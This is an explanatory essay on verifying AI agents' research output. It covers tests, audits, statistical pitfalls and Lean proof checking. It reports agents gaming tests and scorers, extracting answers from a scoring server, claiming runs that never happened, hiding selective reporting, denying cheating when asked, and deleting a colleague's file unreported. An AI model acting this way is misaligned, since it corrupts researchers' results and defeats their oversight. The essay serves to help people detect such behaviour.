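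Besides finding bugs, people also review code to share knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing, according to earlier work by Bacchelli and Bird that Newman and colleagues draw on. In Newman and colleagues' own survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. An agent could write a bug-free ablation that removes the wrong component, and only someone who knows what the experiment is for would notice. The survey is good evidence that reviewers look for such errors, but it doesn't measure how many they catch.

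Reviewing also keeps people familiar with their own code. One developer in Dhanorkar's study spent quite a while working out how to change a font size in code that an agent had written. Another read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

It is less clear how much understanding people are losing. In Newman's survey, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, which is not a significant difference. Signs of decline were clearer in mentoring, where 62% saw fewer opportunities in review, and in learning new approaches to coding, where 50% found review less useful. These answers concern what people get from reviews, so they could leave out understanding lost when people merge code without reading it.

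*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) argues that scientists can now complete a computation without having real command of it. It cites a study in which undergraduates did significantly worse at finding and correcting errors in AI-generated code than at programming tasks set by their instructors. The study compared two kinds of exercise, so it doesn't show that using AI made the students worse, but it does suggest that people who can write code may not be able to check it.

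A researcher has particular reasons to understand the code her agents write, because she has to explain in a paper where her numbers came from and decide what to try next. If she merges a data loader without reading it and a later score looks odd, she may spend days examining the model before she thinks to check the loader.

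## Does a passing test show that the work is right?

Someone with no time to read a new data loader can at least run its tests. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expected. A passing test shows that the code gave the expected output on that input. The code may still be wrong on other inputs, and the test's author may have expected the wrong output.

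A wrong result can pass its tests because they cover too little, because the agent wrote or changed them, or because the agent found a way to satisfy them without doing the task.

### A score that is five points too high

Suppose the researcher asks an agent for a script that scores her language model on 1,000 questions. The script comes with three tests, which check that the scoring function returns 75% when three of four answers match, that the script loads all 1,000 questions, and that two runs on the same model give the same score. All three tests pass, and the code they cover is correct.

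But 200 of the questions are also in the training data. If the model gets 70% of unfamiliar questions right and 95% of those it has trained on, the script reports 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%, when the true score is 70%. The tests all pass because none of them involves the training data.

If she thinks of this, she can ask the agent to add a test for overlap. The agent might write one that compares the questions' ID numbers, assuming that a question has the same number in both sets. If the training set uses different numbers, the test finds no matches and passes. Comparing the text of the questions would catch exact copies but miss paraphrases.

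The agent could also change an existing test. Suppose an older test expects a known baseline to score 70%, but it scores 75% with the new script. Changing the expected value to 75% makes the test pass. That is the right fix if the old value was wrong, so the researcher has to find out why the agent changed it.

Suppose she tells an agent to get the score above 78% and lets it work unsupervised. It could improve the model, add the test questions to the training data, or edit the scoring script if it has write access. All three raise the score. AI researchers call the last two *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a measure while defeating its purpose.

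### What maintainers think of changes that pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares tests with human judgment on real software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to grade an AI's fixes for 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues, and either accepted each one or asked for corrections. In METR's main scores, a change counts as accepted only if it passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it.

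METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change, and it mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so a rejection doesn't always mean that something is wrong. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but on tasks of about eight minutes if it meant that maintainers would merge the work.

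The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the code was poor quality, broke something else or didn't properly fix the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weak. The news site The Decoder stressed that many rejections were for functional errors, not style.

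Clumsy code can still produce a correct figure, so "about half" is probably too high an estimate of how many passing results would be wrong in a researcher's project. But her tests are probably weaker than these, which came from mature projects. Few of the researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' study mentioned automated tests.

The five models also had just one attempt, with no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. All are more than a year old, so current agents may well do better. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and flaws in test design now limit the benchmark's value as a measure of progress (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Contamination means the solutions may have been in a model's training data, so a pass is weaker evidence of its ability.

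An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had worse results for the agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' own tests, which it couldn't see. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks themselves. All four also included too few tests, so a later agent could have broken working code without causing a test to fail.

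### How often agents cheat

METR excluded several of those attempts because the agent had found the original human solution online. How often agents now do this sort of thing depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

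| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The difference between cheating rates of 1% and 50% is real, but small differences between models mean little because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5).

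These percentages don't directly measure how often agents would produce wrong research results. The scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat, which many research tasks may not, and deleting a colleague's file is a different kind of failure from faking a score. The low rates may also understate how often agents misbehave. In November, METR's *Notes* reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behavior from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognizes a trap may behave better than it would in real work.

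Measured rates also depend on how someone looks for cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An AI monitor reads the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. All five models in its security tests cheated. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they said their actions were wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A researcher therefore can't rely on an agent to admit to cheating.

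*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs, in which 22 models each attempted 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The aim was to find a flag, a hidden piece of text meant to show that the agent had broken in. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of runs but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models had looked up published solutions, and others had read the flag from the system that ran the test.

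The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tests by cheating. Similar instructions are worth including in a briefing, though they won't stop every agent from cheating.

Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier audit by the US standards agency, NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a security benchmark. The two aren't directly comparable, because NIST's figure is a share of all logs rather than of passes and comes from different models. NIST had people confirm each case, which guards against false alarms but not against cheating its search tool missed.

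In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found lower rates among 13 older models, from 0% to 13.9%. The shortcuts there were closer to the ones a researcher might worry about, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information near the task.

Finding a cheat in a long research run is hard even for someone who knows it is there. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 records of research agents at work, which Meta released in October. Every record contains cheating, which occurred naturally in 41 of them and was planted by Meta in the other 128. The average record has 264 commands, and typically only one of them is the cheat. Meta asked AI models to name the exact command. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that is high only when a model finds most of the cheats and raises few false alarms. A researcher who skims the log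 is doing the same search less carefully.

Cheating is easier to detect in short programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets programming problems in which an agent could easily write the expected answers into its code or edit the test file. An AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. A newer approach is to plant shortcuts that leave a trace when used, so that nobody has to judge whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such shortcuts to a well-known set of coding tasks.

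### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

An older method avoids judging by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* rewrites coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for the mean of a list while the test expects a different value. An honest agent follows the instructions and fails, or reports the conflict, so any pass must involve a shortcut.

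In a more famous example, the research group Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 never won a fair game but hacked its environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

These experiments show what a model does when it can succeed only by cheating. They are a poor guide to how often it cheats on tasks it can do, but they suggest a risk of cheating when a target may be out of reach, such as a benchmark score that a researcher's method can't achieve.

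Apparent cheating also depends on how clearly the rules say what is forbidden. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions said that the game would measure "your ability", and the model used a chess engine in all 20 runs without ever disclosing it. When Hoang added a definition saying that the model had to rely on its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that some apparent cheating comes from loose wording. Whether the cause is loose wording or cheating, the person who asked for the work gets an invalid result.

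### What a pass is worth

How much a pass says about a result depends on the agent as well as on the test. Suppose 80 of every 100 results are right, right results always pass, and 30% of wrong results pass too. Then 80 right results and 6 wrong ones pass, and 6 out of 86 is 7%. In general, if a share p of results is right and a share q of the wrong ones pass, the share of passing results that are wrong is

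(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table gives this share for three agents and three tests.

| Share of the agent's results that are right | No test | 60% of wrong results pass | 30% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 23% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% | 13% | 7% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 5% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

If 30% of wrong results pass the test, nearly a quarter of the weakest agent's passing results are wrong, compared with fewer than one in sixty of the strongest agent's. A researcher who moves from routine fixes to something the agent is bad at should therefore trust a pass less, even if her tests are just as good. An agent that games the tests gets more wrong results through them, which moves her toward the left of the table.

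In METR's 2025 review, 12 of the 15 changes failed to do the main thing the task required, and the tests caught 11 of those. But only three changes worked, so one of the four that passed was wrong. The security tasks show the same effect on a larger scale. Only about 21% of the runs that didn't solve the task honestly passed, but honest solutions were so rare that these made up more than a third of all passes.

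The formula assumes one attempt per task, but agents often rerun the tests and revise the code until everything passes. Suppose an agent can do 80 of 100 tasks correctly but never the other 20, and each wrong attempt has a 30% chance of passing. With up to five attempts, 83% of those 20 tasks end in a pass (1 − 0.7⁵), and the share of passing results that are wrong rises from 7% to 17%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent. An agent may instead keep failing the same test for the same reason, which would lower the figure, or use the failures to fit its code to the test, which could raise it. A pass on the fifth attempt therefore deserves closer review than a pass on the first.

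### What tests save the reviewer

Tests are still useful because a failure is usually reliable evidence that something is wrong. Maintainers in the 2026 study looked at AI-written changes that had failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In the 80% example, 14 of every 100 results fail, and the researcher can send them all back without reading them.

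Tests can also shorten her reading. In the earlier model of review, with 80% of results right, she had to read each result for about 16 minutes to keep errors below 5% of what she accepted. Suppose she now discards results that fail the tests and reads each of the rest for five minutes, which in that model catches 39% of errors. About 4.4% of the results she accepts are then wrong, and the number of agents she can keep busy rises from about four to seven.

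Errors that get past the tests are probably harder to spot than others, though this calculation assumes they are not. If nobody thought to test for something, a reader may not think of it either, as with the refunds in Dissanayake's experiment. If five minutes of reading caught only 15% of the remaining errors, 6% of accepted results would be wrong and she would need to read longer.

Once someone has written a test, rerunning it uses almost no resources, and METR notes that it needs no human. The researcher who counted the loader's files by hand on Monday could turn that count into a test that runs every time an agent edits the loader.

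Tests are especially good at catching *regressions*, where a change breaks something that used to work. Suppose one agent renames a setting in the data loader while another writes an analysis script that uses the old name. Each change looks fine by itself, and someone reading the loader's changed lines wouldn't see the script. A test that runs the script on a small sample fails as soon as both changes are merged. The more agents the researcher runs at once, the more such combinations there are, and she can't keep track of them all. Maintainers still rejected some passing changes for breaking other code, so a test suite catches only the regressions somebody has written a test for.

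Checks that cover more of what a reviewer cares about take much longer to write. In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks and grading rules, or more than 800 hours in total. A researcher could justify a small part of that effort for an evaluation script that every experiment will use. Writing a test for a single figure rarely makes sense, because a test that takes twenty minutes to write and saves five minutes of reading per result only breaks even at the fourth result.

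## How do unchecked errors enter research results?

A wrong research result can go unnoticed because an error such as a data loader skipping files breaks nothing and prompts no customer complaints. The researcher often has no correct answer to compare the result with, because the experiment was meant to find one. She then plans her next experiment around the result, and readers of her paper may do the same.

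Other scientists don't reliably find such errors later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites large replication projects that reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, and a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce 26% of them. Journals retract at most a few papers per thousand. Some failures to reproduce results have innocent explanations, such as lost code, but it seems clear that many errors remain uncorrected after publication.

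An agent's error can also start long before it causes a visible symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Few of these runs were research tasks, so the percentages may not apply to research. But a reviewer who reads only the end of a run could easily miss the point where the error entered.

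### Six ways for a result to be wrong

Many of the clearest recent cases come from *Into the Unknown* by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). They gave nine AI agents 15 scientific papers, each with a follow-up idea from a scientist, usually one of the paper's authors. Each agent researched all 15 ideas and wrote a paper on each, for a total of 135 papers.

*Data leakage* means that information from the test set gets into training or tuning and inflates the score. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested for it by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a valid method could hardly score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2, an open-source system that writes whole papers, reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It hadn't looked at the test labels, but in some runs it had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or made-up data, and the finished paper didn't always disclose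 this. Newer agents do sometimes misuse test data. In 23 of Lee's 135 papers, the agent had used held-out data during development.

A wrong baseline can make a bad method look good. Suppose a published method scores 70, but the agent reproduces it with a poor learning rate and gets 66. The researcher's new method scores 68, so a two-point loss looks like a two-point gain. The setup of a comparison can matter as much. In Lee's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when using 80% of the data but lost to it when using all the data. The agent acknowledged both outcomes, but a paper that gave only the first would have looked sound.

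Selective reporting can mislead without any false statement. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement was left.

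Some AI research systems have a built-in tendency to use test scores when choosing which experiments to pursue, although the test set is supposed to stay out of such decisions. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and let it choose which to take forward. The candidate with the worst training and validation results also had the worst test score, and the system never chose it. When the researchers reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, the system chose that candidate 49% of the time.

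A metric can be misread or badly chosen. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI-written paper that treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so it presented the baseline's cost of 1,035.1 as the best result in the comparison when it was the worst. The choice of metric can also be arbitrary. The system Agent Laboratory could report either or both of two equally valid accuracy measures. It reported only the first in all 20 runs with one order of the instructions, but both in 17 of 20 runs with the order reversed.

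Results can also describe work that never happened. In one of Lee's cases, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built its completion check from the script's list, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started. False claims of completed work appeared in 68 of the 135 papers.

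Numbers with no source at all seem to be less common than misattributed ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check. In this study it would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, so the researcher has to find out which run produced each number.

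Finally, a conclusion can be too strong even when the numbers are right. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that analyzes scientific datasets. The system concluded from measurements of cooled mouse brains that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the human scientists had. It also ruled out that the cells were making new ones, but settling that question would take measurements over time, and the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment. Rerunning the code would have confirmed the numbers without exposing this error.

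### What audits have found

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, or about 17 days. They then recruited volunteers to review the papers. In three weeks, 55 reviewers completed 282 usable reviews, but 26 papers still had none. The table compares this audit with three others.

| Audit | What it covered | Who checked | Code and logs | Result |
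|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers by nine agents | An AI judge | Yes | 114 papers (84%) failed an integrity check |
| Tang and colleagues | 140 papers by one system | Human volunteers | Yes | 39 papers (28%) flagged for integrity problems |
| Mitchener and colleagues | 102 statements from three reports | Expert scientists | No | 21% of statements inaccurate |
| *The More You Automate, the Less You See* | 800 cases, half of them flawed by design | An AI classifier | Compared both | 51% classified correctly from the paper alone, 74% with code and logs |

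The first two rates differ so much partly because Lee's standard was stricter, with a single violation enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra's papers met 98% of the individual integrity conditions, yet four of its 15 papers failed. The other agents did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol passing on six papers, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the remaining six agents on none.

The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so the best-scoring agent was grading its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. So the ranking looks more trustworthy than the 84%, although 30 papers are too few to be sure of either.

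Tang's 28% may be too low. About a third of the reviewed papers had only one reviewer, and reviewers often described a problem without formally flagging it. 44% of the reviews mentioned at least one problem of the kinds the audit looked for, most often a flaw in the experimental design, such as an unfair comparison or missing bad runs. The reviewers worked for the system's developers as volunteers, and three quarters of them used a language model while preparing their reviews, mostly to summarize or polish.

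Only one of the four audits tested whether code and logs help the checker. With them, the classifier in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* caught 78% of the flawed cases instead of 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones instead of 44%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives newer figures for the same study, in which accuracy rises from 53.7% to 81.5%. The researchers planted some of the flaws, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Tang's reviewers all had the code, so we can't tell what they would have missed without it.

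Kosmos's checkers, by contrast, couldn't see the original code, so they reproduced each statement with their own analysis or looked for support in the literature. This takes longer, but it keeps checkers from inheriting the agent's mistakes. They found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, 82.1% of those about the literature, and only 57.9% of those that interpreted the results. Kosmos tended to treat statistically significant findings as scientifically important.

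An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code in at most 12 hours. Reading them all at 200 lines an hour, the upper end of the inspection guidance for code, would take 210 hours. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, so if a fifth are wrong, a scientist who wants to build on one discovery has about five errors to find. Some will be harmless, but she can't know which without checking. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that finding the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time.

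Earlier audits are now mainly of historical interest. *MLR-Bench* (2025), which introduced a set of 201 machine-learning research tasks, reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. A 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues found that five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of seven manuscripts contained wrong numbers. The tests differ too much to measure a trend, but GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes out of 15 suggest that the best agents have improved.

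All these systems worked with little or no human help, so the audits show roughly what a researcher would accept if she approved everything. Her own agents may do better because she gives them narrower tasks and can correct them as they work.

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic has tried directing parallel agents without reading most of what they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can teach it. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

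The problem has a single score, the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60%, the student gets 75% and the best possible is 80%, the student has gained 15 of the 20 possible points, so the score is 0.75.

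Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents chose their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and got scores by sending their predictions to a separate server that held the correct answers.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding questions, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program. They extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. One agent trained models with many random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), kept the best one and used it to train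 the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that used tricks like these.

The 0.97 is probably still too high as a measure of how well the method works in general, because the agents could check the test score as often as they liked. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within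 the noise. They suspect their own implementation was partly to blame.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, specifically finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting. This bottleneck still limits human checking, but much of the work comes before the agents start.

The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them, which counts against the claim that review limits how many agents one person can direct. They did not need to read every failed attempt because they had a score they could mostly trust. But they had deliberately chosen a problem with one objective measure, and Anthropic notes that most alignment problems are not so neat. A researcher can use a score to find out whether a component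 of her method matters, but she has to read the analysis to learn why.

### The best of forty

Picking the winner from a large search causes errors even if no agent cheats. Suppose forty agents each test a different change to a model, and none of the changes has any effect. Each agent uses a statistical test at the 5% level, which reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

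1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

On average, two of the 40 experiments will give a significant result by chance. If the researcher reads only the winning report, she sees one experiment with sound code, correct numbers and a significant result. She could review it perfectly and still accept a false finding, because she hasn't seen the other 39 reports.

The same thing happens with benchmark scores. If forty runs of equally good methods average 70 with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 72.2, but someone who runs that method again should expect 70.

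| Experiments with no real effect | Chance of at least one false finding | Average lead of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 40 | 87% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |

Agents often try many analyses of the same data. This raises the error rate less than the same number of independent tests would, because the analyses tend to agree. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured this with eleven language models, which each analyzed 240 experiments with no real effect. Over ten rounds, a model could adjust its analysis after seeing the result. The models reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, compared with the 40% expected from ten independent tests.

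Agents can search this way without being told to. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents reanalyze data from Card and Krueger's study of minimum wages and employment. The p-values they reported bunched just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, mostly because the agents had tried different specifications, including different measures of employment. How much they did this depended on the model and the task.

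### What a record and a held-out test change

A record of all runs shows the researcher how many experiments there were. If there were forty, she can require a p-value below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, which brings the chance of any false finding back to just under 5%. She can also see whether similar changes helped, and neither step requires her to read all forty reports.

The record has to include failed and abandoned runs, but agents don't keep records reliably. In Lee's benchmark, 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records, although the instructions had asked for items such as a plan written before the evaluation and a log for each random seed. It is safer for the software that launches the runs to record them automatically. Wen and colleagues stored their most important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident.

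A held-out test is run on data that neither the researcher nor the agents have used. She takes the best result of the forty experiments and tests it once. If the effect isn't real, it has a 5% chance of passing, so the overall chance of a false finding drops from 87% to about 4.4%. If she instead retests every experiment that looked significant, the overall chance is about 9.5%. A held-out test works even if nobody counted the attempts. But real effects also have to pass twice, so if each test detects a real effect 80% of the time, only 64% of real effects pass both.

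This protection lasts only while the agent has not seen the held-out data. If it learns its score on them and tries again, it has started another search. For the same reason, it helps to choose the analysis before seeing the data. When the eleven language models had to commit to each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, their false-positive rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

Scientists often get similar protection from preregistration, publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration fails when the research instrument is a language model that is already available, because a researcher can run the analysis first and register it afterwards. As the paper's title suggests, the researcher could instead commit to a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

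A held-out test also can't catch an error that affects both the held-out data and the original data. If the researcher's data loader skips the same kind of file in each, both scores will be wrong in the same way. Wen and colleagues found that some methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding data also did well on test questions from different sources, because those questions had the same patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

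Anthropic's follow-up experiment used several of these safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran teams of five agents on ten known problems, such as models that deceive or flatter their users. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than a person could check by rerunning them. Before each run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. An AI monitor compared the description with the code. The experiment also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and on that benchmark the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems.

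A second monitor searched the records afterwards and found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had only rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor may have missed some cheating, though Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

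The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems that people had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy results and therefore biased upward.

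## Can machines take over the checking?

Chen and colleagues left most of the checking in their experiment to machines. How much a researcher can hand over this way depends on how conclusive the machine's check is. A proof checker can rule out mistakes in a chain of reasoning, while an AI reviewer provides only a judgment that may be wrong.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read the proof itself. Tests are much weaker. To check that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a test might try the first thousand values of n, but a proof covers every n.

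Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2, shows how much human review this saves. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version of a later, simplified proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Lean version contains about 13 million lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, the upper end of the inspection guidance, reading it would take 65,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work.

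Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Their only mathematical input was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do first. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded when they used Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which.

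The company Axiom Math later formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many minor ones such as typos.

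*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. The dozens of agents may average only a few per person, but the code averages about 1.4 million lines per person, far more than anyone could read in 24 days.

A proof checker keeps the interaction time in the fan-out formula from growing with the length of the proof. Whether an agent works for an hour or a week, the person has to read only the statement and its definitions.

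Such projects don't always need a laboratory's resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

### What people still have to check

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a Lean file can compile while assuming something impossible or proving less than its author intended. Suppose an agent proves that training always converges when the learning rate is both below zero and above one. The theorem is true because no such learning rate exists, but it's useless. Lean would still accept the proof, because it can't detect that the researcher wanted a different theorem.

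Software can easily close some other loopholes. An agent can mark a step as unproved with the placeholder "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Fermat proof uses only the three standard ones. Anthropic also used a tool to compare the theorem with a reference statement, and checked the whole proof with a second, independently written kernel.

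How much a person still has to read depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in terms of whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, already had its own version of the statement. The agents defined many advanced concepts for the proof, often in restricted forms, but none of those definitions appear in the final statement, so they can't weaken it.

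The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check in this way because its statement contains the list of groups. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and each needs a correct definition. If one family's definition accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial.

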